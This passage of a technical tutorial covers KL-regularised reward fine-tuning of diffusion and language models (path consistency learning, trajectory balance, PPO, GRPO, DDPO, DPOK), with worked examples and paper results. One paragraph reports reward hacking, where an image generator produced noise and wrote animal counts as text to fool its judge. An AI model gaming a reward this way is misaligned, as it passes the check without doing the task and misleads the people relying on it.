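For a diffusion model, $s$ is the noisy sample $x_t$ and $s'$ is the slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$. In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, for the step from the start to B, the left side is $0.742 + \ln 0.429$ and the right side is $1.504 + \ln 0.2$, both about −0.105.

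Adding up the equations for $k$ consecutive steps cancels every soft value except those at the two ends:

$$\frac{v(s_j)}{\alpha} + \sum_{i=j}^{j+k-1} \log p^*(s_{i+1} \mid s_i) = \frac{v(s_{j+k})}{\alpha} + \sum_{i=j}^{j+k-1} \log p_{\text{pre}}(s_{i+1} \mid s_i).$$

Over a whole path, the soft value at the start is $\alpha \log Z$ and the one at the end is the reward, which leaves

$$\log Z + \log p^*(\text{path}) = \frac{r(x)}{\alpha} + \log p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path}).$$

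This version contains no soft values of partial outputs. For B1, it gives $\ln(0.381/0.1) - 2.079 = -0.742$, which is $-\log Z$. The other three outputs give the same number. Uehara and colleagues omit $\log Z$ from the whole-path equation, although it appears in their proof. Without it, the equation holds only if $Z = 1$.

### Why zero error means the optimum

The optimal model satisfies these equations, but training relies on the converse. Suppose a model $p_\theta$ and some constant $C$ satisfy the whole-path equation on every path. Then

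$$C\, p_\theta(\text{path}) = p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path})\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}.$$

Summing over all paths gives $C$ on the left, because probabilities sum to one, and $Z$ on the right. So $C = Z$ and $p_\theta$ is the optimal model, and we don't need to know $Z$ in advance.

The one-step equation works similarly. Let $V$ be a guess at the soft values, with $V(x) = r(x)$ for finished outputs. If $V$ and $p_\theta$ satisfy the equation at every step, exponentiating it and summing over the next states gives the soft Bellman equation. That equation determines the values from the end backwards, so $V = v$ and the steps of $p_\theta$ are optimal too. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) proved this converse for the original version of PCL in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*.

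The optimal model has zero error on every path, so it minimises the average squared error over paths from any distribution. Training can therefore use old samples, human-written texts and molecules from a search program without importance weights.

This no longer works if a search engine or a user intervenes during generation. The equation then holds only on average over their replies, but the loss squares the error for each reply. The average squared error exceeds the square of the average error by the error's variance, so the loss is biased. Nachum and colleagues note that Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions, has the same problem.

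### Paths missing from the data

The optimal model always has zero loss, and if the data cover every path, no other model does. Suppose instead that the data for the four-output example include A0, A1 and B0 but never B1. The whole-path equation then requires $C\,p_\theta(x)$ to be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. A model that gives B1 any probability $q$ below one can meet all three conditions with $C = 1.3/(1-q)$. For example, $q = 0$ with $C = 1.3$ and $q = 0.9$ with $C = 13$ are both possible, as is the correct $q = 0.381$ with $C = 2.1$.

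Training would get the proportions of A0, A1 and B0 right, but the probability of B1 would depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalises. Weighted maximum likelihood would instead push B1 towards zero. If $Z$ were known, the probabilities of the three known outputs would have to add up to 0.619, and the remainder would go to B1. With several missing outputs, knowing $Z$ would determine only their total probability.

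In *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) therefore require the data distribution to give positive probability to every output that $p^*$ can produce. The minimum is in the same place for any data distribution that meets this requirement. But a finite dataset can't cover every output, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. With limited samples, it still matters a great deal whether they include good outputs.

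### One-step loss with a value network

The one-step equation leads to the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{v_\phi(s)}{\alpha} + \log p_\theta(s' \mid s) - \frac{v_\phi(s')}{\alpha} - \log p_{\text{pre}}(s' \mid s)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $v_\phi$ is a second network that estimates soft values, and the actual reward replaces it for finished outputs. Uehara and colleagues update the two networks separately. For the value network, they freeze the generative model and the next state's value, so only $v_\phi(s)$ changes. For the generative model, they freeze both values. The original PCL instead lets gradients flow through the values at both ends.

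Suppose that training starts from the pretrained model, with $v_\phi$ zero for every partial output. In the example, the step from B to B1 then has an error of −2.079, so the updates raise both the estimated value of B and the probability of the digit 1 after B. The step from the start to B has an error of zero, so the letter probabilities don't change until the estimated value of B has risen. In a diffusion model with 50 steps, information about the reward must pass back through 50 such equations.

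The $k$-step equation shortens this process by directly relating values $k$ steps apart. It requires value estimates only at the ends of each $k$-step stretch, and Uehara and colleagues suggest that it could speed up training.

### Whole-path losses

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, use the whole-path equation and call the resulting loss *relative trajectory balance*:

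$$\Big(\log Z_\phi + \log \frac{p_\theta(\text{path})}{p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path})} - \frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\log Z_\phi$ is a single learned number or, if there are prompts, a network that predicts it from the prompt. The gradient is twice the error times the gradient of $\log p_\theta(\text{path})$, which is a sum over steps, so training can save memory by computing the gradient for only some of the steps. Training also doesn't require differentiating through the sampling process or the reward. However, every step on a path shares one error, so it may take many paths to find out which steps helped.

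Venkatraman and colleagues usually keep the distribution of the starting noise fixed, so its probability cancels from the ratio. Summing the equation over all trajectories from a given starting point then shows that the error can be zero only if every starting point has the same soft value. The initial value function bias therefore affects this loss too, unless the sampler makes the final sample independent of the starting noise.

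One can also estimate $\log Z$ from a batch of $B$ samples for the same prompt:

$$\widehat{\log Z} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \Big(\frac{r(x_i)}{\alpha} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x_i)}\Big).$$

With this estimate, the average loss is the variance of $\log (p_\theta/p_{\text{pre}}) - r/\alpha$ across the batch, which is known as *VarGrad*. For diffusion models, the probabilities are those of whole paths. If the samples come from the current model, the estimate averages $J(p_\theta)/\alpha$, which is below $\log Z$ until training reaches the optimum. In the four-output example, this average starts at 0.485, while $\log Z$ is 0.742. The low estimate does not change the final solution, because the variance is zero only when the difference is the same for every output.

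$\log Z$ can be learned or estimated from each batch. If every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, the batch estimate rises with the rewards and the model learns little or nothing from the batch. A learned $\log Z$ also reflects earlier batches, so an unusually good batch can still raise the probability of all its answers. But an error in the learned value pushes the probabilities of all the sampled outputs in the same wrong direction. Venkatraman and colleagues recommend the batch estimate to stabilise training, especially when there are many prompts.

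Fawkes and Hartford describe a less compute-intensive variant that the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models used. It replaces the estimate with the average reward, which is accurate as long as the model stays very close to its reference. The reference is the model that generated the samples, not a fixed pretrained model, so the tilt accumulates over successive rounds.

### Predicting reward differences

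Subtracting the whole-path equation for one output from that for another removes $\log Z$ altogether:

$$\log \frac{p^*(a)}{p_{\text{pre}}(a)} - \log \frac{p^*(b)}{p_{\text{pre}}(b)} = \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\alpha}.$$

For A1 and B1, the left side is $\ln(0.381/0.4) - \ln(0.381/0.1) = -1.386$, which equals the right side, $\ln 2 - \ln 8$. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues turn this equation into a loss for image generators. Their method, Proximal Reward Difference Prediction, generates several images per prompt and penalises the squared error in the equation for every pair of images. They prove that the loss is zero exactly when the model is optimal.

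For any batch of numbers, the average squared difference over all pairs is twice the sample variance, so without further modifications the pairwise loss and the variance loss have the same gradient up to a constant factor. Deng and colleagues add clipping, which limits how far each denoising step's log-ratio can move from its value under a recent snapshot of the model, and they use the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses. Without clipping, training soon produced images of noise.

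They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 against two models of human preference, HPSv2 and PickScore, and compared the results with DDPO, a policy-gradient method. The small runs used 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a squirrel", and the large runs used more than 100,000.

| | Stable Diffusion | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2, 45 prompts | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| HPSv2, large run, training prompts | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
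| HPSv2, large run, unseen photo prompts | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 |
| PickScore, 45 prompts | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| PickScore, large run, training prompts | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |

The methods are close on the small task, but in the large runs DDPO made the model worse than before fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that DDPO keeps a separate record of past rewards for each prompt. The large runs drew 64 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds, so the average prompt came up less than once and its record held almost no rewards. The experiment shows that PRDP works at this scale, but it is weaker evidence that a squared loss is better than a policy gradient.

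Another experiment illustrates why coverage matters. Deng and colleagues trained one model on 51,200 images from the original Stable Diffusion and another on images from recent snapshots of the model being trained. Both runs used the same number of reward evaluations and the same number of updates, and in theory they have the same optimum. The second model matched the first's final score after about 10 of its 100 rounds and kept improving.

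### From PCL to generative flow networks

PCL was originally a general reinforcement learning method that didn't involve a pretrained model. Nachum and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the reward, which is equivalent to a KL penalty relative to a uniform policy. They wanted to combine the stability of policy gradients with the ability of Q-learning to reuse old data.

Ordinary Q-learning has trouble with stretches of several steps, because the rewards that follow a poor action don't show what the best action would have earned. The soft equation holds on poor paths as well, since it includes the log-probability of every choice. PCL could therefore train on long stretches of both new and stored episodes. Nachum and colleagues selected most of the stored episodes in proportion to their exponentiated reward, and PCL outperformed strong Q-learning and actor-critic baselines on several benchmarks.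 (An actor-critic method trains a policy together with an estimate of its expected reward.)

In 2018, the same researchers replaced the entropy bonus with a KL penalty and called the result Trust-PCL. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they aimed to make better use of data than methods such as PPO, which limit each update but need fresh samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2018), which tested Trust-PCL on simulated robots, describes the penalty's reference as an earlier version of the policy. Fine-tuning towards $p^*$ uses the same loss but keeps the pretrained model as the reference throughout.

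Research on *generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) arrived at closely related losses from a different problem. A GFlowNet learns to build objects such as molecules step by step, so that each object $x$ appears with probability proportional to a positive score $R(x)$. Several sequences of steps may produce the same molecule. The method therefore also uses a *backward policy* $p_B$, which gives the probability of each route to a finished object. The *trajectory balance* condition is

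$$Z\, p_\theta(\text{path}) = R(x)\, p_B(\text{path} \mid x),$$

and *detailed balance* is the corresponding condition for a single step. Uehara and colleagues identify detailed balance with the one-step consistency equation and trajectory balance with the whole-path one.

To train a GFlowNet to sample from the reward-tilted distribution, we can set its reward to $R(x) = p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\alpha}$. For a diffusion model, $p_{\text{pre}}(x)$ is intractable. But if $p_B$ is the pretrained model's distribution over the paths to $x$, the product $p_{\text{pre}}(x)\, p_B(\text{path} \mid x)$ equals $p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path})$, which is easy to compute. Substituting this into the trajectory balance condition gives relative trajectory balance. For a language model, $p_B$ is always 1 because only one path leads to each token sequence.

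### The dispute over 25 clusters

Venkatraman and colleagues presented relative trajectory balance as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they described as biased and prone to mode collapse. They illustrated it mainly with a small diffusion model whose two-dimensional samples form 25 Gaussian clusters. The target distribution kept only nine of these clusters. Relative trajectory balance came close to the target. Reinforcement learning collapsed without a KL penalty, and still gave an inaccurate distribution with a carefully tuned one.

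This result is surprising because KL-regularised reinforcement learning has $p^*$ as its exact optimum. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) responded with a proof and a new experiment in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers.

The proof is short. For a reward that depends only on the finished output, the error in the whole-path version of Trust-PCL is

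$$-V(s_0) + r(x) + \alpha \log \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(\text{path})}{p_\theta(\text{path})}.$$

Setting $V(s_0) = \alpha \log Z_\phi$ makes this $-\alpha$ times the error in relative trajectory balance, so the squared losses differ only by the constant factor $\alpha^2$. Relative trajectory balance is therefore equivalent to path consistency learning, an existing method for KL-regularised reinforcement learning, although it was presented as an alternative to KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

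Deleu and colleagues then traced the failure on the 25 clusters to two meanings of the word "reward". In the GFlowNet literature, it means the positive score that multiplies the probability, which corresponds to $e^{r/\alpha}$, while in reinforcement learning it means $r$. The original experiment gave the GFlowNet score to the reinforcement learning algorithm, whose optimum exponentiates it again. An output with a score of zero, which should have zero probability, then keeps a factor of $e^0 = 1$, while differences among high scores become much larger. Making the same mistake in the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$ would replace the rewards with 1, 2, 1 and 8, and raise the target probability of B1 from 0.381 to 0.986.

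With the right reward, REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, recovered the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance. Deleu and colleagues also moved the log-ratio penalty into the reward and collected samples with the same exploratory policy that relative trajectory balance had used. To correct for that policy, they weighted each sample by the square root of the probability ratio, which keeps the weights more even than the full ratio would.

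The rerun therefore doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the reward alone. But the original comparison can't support the claim against reinforcement learning, since even a perfect algorithm would have reached the wrong distribution.

Penalising the path KL leads to the same optimum as penalising the output KL unless the starting noise creates a bias, and relative trajectory balance depends on the same condition. So Venkatraman and colleagues are also wrong to argue in the 2024 paper that the reinforcement learning method DPOK is biased because it penalises the path KL.

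The results of the larger experiments were less one-sided from the start. In one, the researchers fine-tuned an image model to generate a single class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. FID measures the distance between the generated images and real images of that class, so lower is better.

| | Average log-probability of the class | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative trajectory balance | −2.16 | 0.47 | 0.244 |
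| DPOK, with KL penalty | −2.44 | 0.53 | 0.242 |
| DDPO, without KL penalty | about 0 | 1.77 | 0.158 |

The differences between the first two rows are small compared with the variation across classes. Deleu and colleagues add that the code released with the 2024 paper uses plain REINFORCE for the baselines, without the clipping that DPOK and DDPO normally include. They also show that relative trajectory balance is closely related to an ordinary policy gradient when it uses the current model's own samples, as it did in this experiment.

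Path consistency learning is still more convenient in that it can learn from samples the current model didn't generate. If a good image is already available, one can add noise to it step by step and train on the resulting path in reverse, even if the current model would almost never generate that image. Deleu and colleagues expect methods that can learn from such samples to have clearer advantages on harder tasks, but their paper doesn't test this.

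The loss also works for text. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model to write the missing fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, rewarding it for making the last sentence likely. BLEU-4, which measures overlap with the original sentence, rose from 0.014 with prompting alone to 0.025 after training on 1,000 examples. Supervised training on 50,000 examples reached 0.031.

### Changing the shape of the loss

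Squaring the error is only one way to penalise it. On samples from the current model, the squared loss has the same average gradient as reverse KL. Fawkes and Hartford extend this correspondence to the *f-divergences*, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Let $\Delta = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p^*(x)$ be the error for one output. Their loss for a convex function $f$ is

$$L_f(\Delta) = \int_0^{\Delta} \big(f'(e^t) - f'(1)\big)\, dt.$$

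The function $f(u) = u \log u$ defines reverse KL and gives $\Delta^2/2$. Forward KL gives $e^{-\Delta} + \Delta - 1$. Every loss in the family is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, so they all have the same optimum and work with any data that cover it. They differ in how much they penalise probabilities that are too low compared with those that are too high. A shape parameter controls this balance:

| Divergence | Shape parameter | Loss if the probability is 20 times too low | Loss if it is 20 times too high |
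|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Hellinger | 0.5 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pearson chi-squared | 2 | 2.0 | 16.1 |

(The figures use $\Delta = \pm 3$, and $e^3$ is about 20.) When $Z$ is unknown, the method chooses the value of $\log Z$ that minimises the loss on the current batch. For the squared loss, this is the VarGrad estimate.

The exponentials cause numerical problems when the KL coefficient is small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.005$, the factor $e^{r/\alpha}$ can reach $e^{200}$. Fawkes and Hartford therefore multiply $\Delta$ by $\alpha$ before applying the loss function and divide the result by $\alpha$. This keeps the numbers manageable and does not change when the error is zero.

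The first test of the losses used a grid with high rewards in its four corners and low rewards between them. Models trained with the forward KL or Hellinger loss found all four corners, faster than those trained with standard trajectory balance. Models trained with the Pearson loss settled in the first corner they found. On three molecule-design tasks, a shape parameter of 0.75 gave more diverse molecules than the standard loss, and 1.2 led to mode collapse. Raising the parameter gradually from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best combination of diversity and reward.

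They also repeated an experiment from the 2024 paper, in which a model of handwritten digits learns to produce only even or only odd ones. Standard relative trajectory balance, which uses the squared loss, produced too many 0s and 6s among the even digits, while the other losses spread the digits more evenly. So the squared loss doesn't guarantee good coverage in practice, even though its optimum has the right proportions.

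The last test trained language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using samples generated 50 updates earlier. Losses at one end of the range again gave more varied answers, while those at the other end gave higher reward. None of them needed clipping or importance weights.

### Trajectory balance for diffusion language models

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) applies trajectory balance to language models that start from a fully masked text and fill in the tokens over several steps. The order varies, so many paths can lead to the same text. Reward alone doesn't determine how the model should divide probability among these paths, and a policy gradient reinforces whichever ones the model samples. A path sampled slightly more often early on receives more reinforcement, which makes the model sample it even more often.

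Ahmadi and colleagues call this *trajectory locking*, and prove that collapsing to a single path also means collapsing to a single answer. Their argument applies to reward maximisation without a penalty, because a KL penalty on paths already removes the indifference between them by favouring the pretrained model's proportions.

TraFL uses the whole-path loss with a small network that predicts $\log Z$ from the prompt. The experiments fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion language model, with five samples per prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or working program and 0 otherwise.

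In practice, the loss departs from the exact equation. Exact path probabilities are unavailable, so the program hides a random number of tokens in the finished text, predicts them all at once, and averages their log-probabilities. This average stays on the scale of a single token however long the text is, so the reward multiplier in TraFL isn't directly comparable to $1/\alpha$. The loss also depends only on the finished text, so it doesn't control the proportions of different paths, as Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge.

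The second departure is to subtract the average reward of each prompt's samples, which reduces variance. If all five samples for a prompt are correct, their adjusted rewards are then the same as if all five were wrong. This gives up some of the advantage of a learned $\log Z$, which could otherwise reflect the difference between the two cases.

The results are still good. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of five answers, each up to 256 tokens long, is correct.

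| | Base model | TraFL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.2 | 54.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 59.1 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming, held out) | 53.8 | 62.6 |

TraFL gained 2.0 points on average across four benchmarks at two maximum lengths, and was the only method compared that improved on the base model in all eight settings. The other two methods, ESPO and JustGRPO, scored below the base model on LiveCodeBench. ESPO did better than TraFL on a separate set of algebra problems at 256 tokens, but not at 512.

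Ahmadi and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge which of two sets of correct solutions used a wider range of approaches. On MATH-500, it rated TraFL's set as more varied for 12.4% of problems and the base model's for 5.1%, and rated the rest as ties. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 31.2% and 19.3%. When the sets included incorrect answers, TraFL had no advantage on LiveCodeBench.

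The paper attributes much of the benefit to the learned $\log Z$, and argues that DMPO, a weighted maximum likelihood method that normalises its weights within each batch, still suffers from trajectory locking. DMPO had no public model to test under the same conditions, so the paper supports this claim about DMPO only with theory. The theoretical argument is also open to doubt, because TraFL too trains only on answers sampled from its current model.

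## Policy gradients and PPO

Path consistency learning enforces an equation that holds at the optimum, whereas a *policy gradient* method optimises the objective $J$ directly. A policy gradient method samples outputs from the current model, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate how a small change in the weights $\theta$ would change $J$.

### The gradient of the penalised objective

As a sum over outputs, the objective is

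$$J(p_\theta) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\Big[r(x) - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\Big].$$

The weights appear both in front of the bracket and inside it. Differentiating the part inside gives $-\alpha \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x) = -\alpha \nabla \sum_x p_\theta(x)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. For the part in front, the identity $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$ turns the sum back into an average over the model's own samples:

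$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\Big[\Big(r(x) - \alpha \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{pre}}(x)}\Big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, with a KL penalty added to the reward. The vector $\nabla \log p_\theta(x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make $x$ more probable. Each sample's vector is multiplied by its *penalised reward*, the expression in large brackets. The reward's own gradient never appears. (The log ratio is only one of several ways to estimate the penalty from samples.)

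In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, every log ratio is zero before training, so B1 has a penalised reward of 2.079. This falls as B1 becomes more common. At $p^*$ it is $2.079 - \ln(0.381/0.1) = 0.742$, and the penalised reward of A0 is $0 - \ln(0.190/0.4)$, also 0.742. All four outputs have the same penalised reward at $p^*$, $\alpha \log Z$, so the average gradient is zero.

### Baselines

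Even at the optimum, each sample's update still raises its own probability with a weight of 0.742. These updates cancel on average but not within a small batch, so the model keeps moving at random. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$ from the penalised reward. The expected gradient stays the same, because $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(x)] = b\, \nabla \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0$. The difference is an estimate of the advantage. With $b = \alpha \log Z$, every sample's advantage is zero at the optimum, which removes the gradient noise there.

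Suppose the pretrained model in the example has one adjustable score per output and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. The derivative of $J$ with respect to B1's score is 0.159. A single-sample estimate of this derivative has a variance of 0.33 without a baseline and 0.18 with the average reward as the baseline. Adding 10 to every reward would leave $p^*$ unchanged but raise the variance without a baseline to 12.8. The variance with the baseline would still be 0.18.

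A baseline may depend on the prompt and the partial output, but not on the step the model is about to draw. Many systems therefore train a *value network* to predict the final reward from each partial output. In one run of *DPOK*, which fine-tuned an image generator on the prompt "A dog on the moon", adding a learned baseline raised the final score on the ImageReward preference model from 0.86 to 1.51.

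### Reusing a batch with PPO

REINFORCE needs samples from the current model, so each batch is good for only one update. Generating text or images takes much longer than computing a gradient, which makes this wasteful. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes several updates from each batch. It corrects for the change in the model with an *importance ratio* at each step,

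$$\lambda = \frac{p_\theta(s' \mid s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the batch. If $A$ is the advantage, the average of $\lambda A$ over the batch has the same gradient as before at $p_\theta = p_{\text{old}}$. Further away it becomes unreliable, partly because the ratio corrects the probability of the step but not how often the new model would reach the state $s$. PPO therefore maximises the average of

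$$\min\big(\lambda A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\lambda, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ by the nearest end of that range.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a token with an advantage of 2 had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. After a few updates its probability is 0.13, so $\lambda = 1.3$. The unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO uses 2.4, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient. If updates driven by other tokens had instead lowered its probability to 0.07, the unclipped term would be 1.4 and the clipped term 1.6. PPO would use 1.4, and the gradient would push the probability back up. For a negative advantage, clipping acts only once the probability has fallen by more than 20%.

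(The version of PPO in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues minimises a cost, the negative of the penalised reward. With that sign, the formula should take the larger of the two terms, not the smaller one as printed.)

Clipping only removes a sample's incentive to move its ratio beyond the limit, so the gradients of other samples can still push the ratio past it. Clipping also has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio is 1. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if every update uses a fresh batch, the method reduces to a plain KL-regularised policy gradient, whatever the value of $\epsilon$.

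### Two restraints with different jobs

Clipping keeps the trained model near the model that generated the latest batch, which changes every round, while the KL penalty keeps it near the pretrained model, which stays fixed. The two are easy to confuse, partly because TRPO, the method PPO builds on, uses a KL divergence to limit each update.

Clipping therefore affects only how training proceeds, while the penalty determines where it ends. If clipping held the growth of B1's probability to 20% per round, B1 could still go from 0.1 to 1 in 13 rounds, and with $\alpha = 0$ training would end there. With the penalty, once the model reaches $p^*$, all penalised rewards are equal and the average gradient is zero, with or without clipping. Clipping is still useful because the penalty doesn't prevent a single oversized update from a noisy batch.

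*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used clipping without a KL penalty. This raised the reward, but the image generator also learned to exploit it. When rewarded for images that compress badly, it eventually produced only high-frequency noise. In another run, a vision-language model judged whether images showed the right number of animals. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and one image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

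Uehara and colleagues classify PPO as not "distribution-constrained", because it also works at $\alpha = 0$, where the weighted and path-consistency losses are undefined. They recommend it when the reward is accurate and outputs should score higher than anything in the existing data. This is reasonable for small $\alpha$, but all three methods have the same optimum at the same positive $\alpha$.

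### GRPO

For a large language model, the value network can be as big as the model itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipped objective but drops the value network. The model generates a group of $G$ outputs for each prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r(x_i) - \mathrm{mean}(r(x_1), \dots, r(x_G))}{\mathrm{std}(r(x_1), \dots, r(x_G))}.$$

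The penalty for diverging from the pretrained model is a separate term in the loss. If two out of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Correct answers then have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and wrong ones (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

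The group average includes the sample's own reward, which a baseline strictly shouldn't. Without the division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient of the reward by $(G-1)/G$. Every step of an output also gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes for images. This is a larger loss of information, which a value network could in principle avoid by distinguishing a good early step from a bad late one.

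Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for the KL-regularised target. This target depends only on $r/\alpha$, so dividing a prompt's rewards by their standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying its KL coefficient by the same number. The effective coefficient is about $0.43\alpha$ for a problem the model solves 25% of the time, but only $0.10\alpha$ for one it solves 99% of the time. The penalty therefore weakens as the model approaches perfect accuracy, and training no longer aims at $p^*$ for any coefficient chosen in advance. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu et al., 2026) omits the division on the grounds that it gives too much influence to very easy or very hard prompts.

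### Policy gradients for diffusion models

A policy gradient requires the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$, and for a diffusion model the probability of a finished image is the intractable integral over all noise paths. Black and colleagues get around this by treating each denoising step as an action. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), relies on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\Big].$$

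The average on the right is over complete paths, so we can estimate it by sampling paths instead of computing the integral. For a normal step with mean $\rho_\theta(x_t, t)$, the log-density depends on $\theta$ only through $\lVert x_{t-1} - \rho_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$, and the difference inside the norm is the noise drawn at that step. The update moves each predicted mean in the direction of that noise if the finished image scores above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scores below.

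*DPOK*, which appeared at almost the same time, adds the KL penalty. The KL of the finished images is as intractable as their probability, so *DPOK* penalises the path KL instead, using the squared-difference formula for each step. For two normal distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the log-ratio of the densities at $x$ is $(\lVert x - m_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - m_1 \rVert^2)/2\sigma^2$. Averaging this over samples from the first distribution gives the formula, $\lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$.

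*DPOK* also leaves out part of the exact gradient to save computation. An early step affects which states come later, and therefore the later penalties, but the algorithm penalises each step only for its own divergence. The soft PPO algorithm of Uehara and colleagues does the same. *DPOK* reports that this works well in practice, but it changes the optimum. In the four-output example at $\alpha = 1$, the digits would still reach their optimal probabilities, but the choice of letter would depend on the expected rewards that follow, 0.462 for A and 1.848 for B, without subtracting the penalty on the digits. A and B would then be equally likely, instead of having probabilities 0.571 and 0.429.

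### Early tests against weighted training

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The three rewards were a small file size after JPEG compression, a large file size, and a predicted aesthetic score. They used the names of 398 animals as prompts for the file-size tasks and 45 for the aesthetic task. Reward-weighted regression drew 10,000 images per round from the current model and made 400 updates on them, weighting images by exponentiated reward or keeping only the top tenth. DDPO drew 256 images per round and made one update with REINFORCE or four with PPO-style clipping. The clipping range was 0.0001, far smaller than usual in reinforcement learning.

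For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on all three tasks, and its clipped version did slightly better than its REINFORCE version. Drawing smaller batches more often helped reward-weighted regression up to a point and then hurt it, but it never matched DDPO. In a separate test on the prompt "wolf", DDPO raised the aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.63 with 20,000 reward evaluations. Steering the pretrained model with the reward's gradient during generation, without fine-tuning, reached 6.14.

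Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's better performance to its use of exact step probabilities. Reward-weighted regression applies its weights to the pretraining loss, which is only a bound on the likelihood, and they consider this theoretically unjustified. That explanation now looks doubtful, because Fan and colleagues later proved that, for flow-matching models, weighting the pretraining loss does fit the reweighted distribution. A simpler explanation is that DDPO's advantages can be negative, so it also learns from bad images, whereas reward-weighted regression only imitates its samples. The comparison also measured reward alone, with no KL penalty on DDPO, and the example images came from the last checkpoint before quality began to deteriorate, which Black and colleagues identified by hand. The comparison is therefore little evidence about which method would come closer to a given $p^*$.

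*DPOK* did include a penalty in both of the methods it compared, supervised fine-tuning and a policy gradient. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward on four prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", with a separate model for each. The supervised method trained on 20,000 images from the pretrained model, weighted by reward, with an extra term that kept the network's predictions close to the pretrained model's. The policy gradient used the same number of images but sampled them from the current model during training.

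The policy gradient reached higher ImageReward scores than the supervised method on all four prompts. The supervised models often produced over-saturated images, and their aesthetic scores sometimes fell below the pretrained model's. Eight human raters also preferred the policy-gradient images on average, for both prompt match and quality. But the two methods differed in their data as well as their losses. The supervised method was not trained on any images from an improved model, so at least some of the gap probably comes from differences in data coverage.

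ImageReward scores improved less with more prompts. The average rose from 0.22 to 0.55 on 104 prompts from the MS-COCO dataset, and from 0.13 to 0.58 on 183 from the DrawBench test set. Aesthetic scores barely changed. Given the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because there is a brand of that name. Fine-tuning on this prompt alone replaced the whiskey with flowers and raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12.

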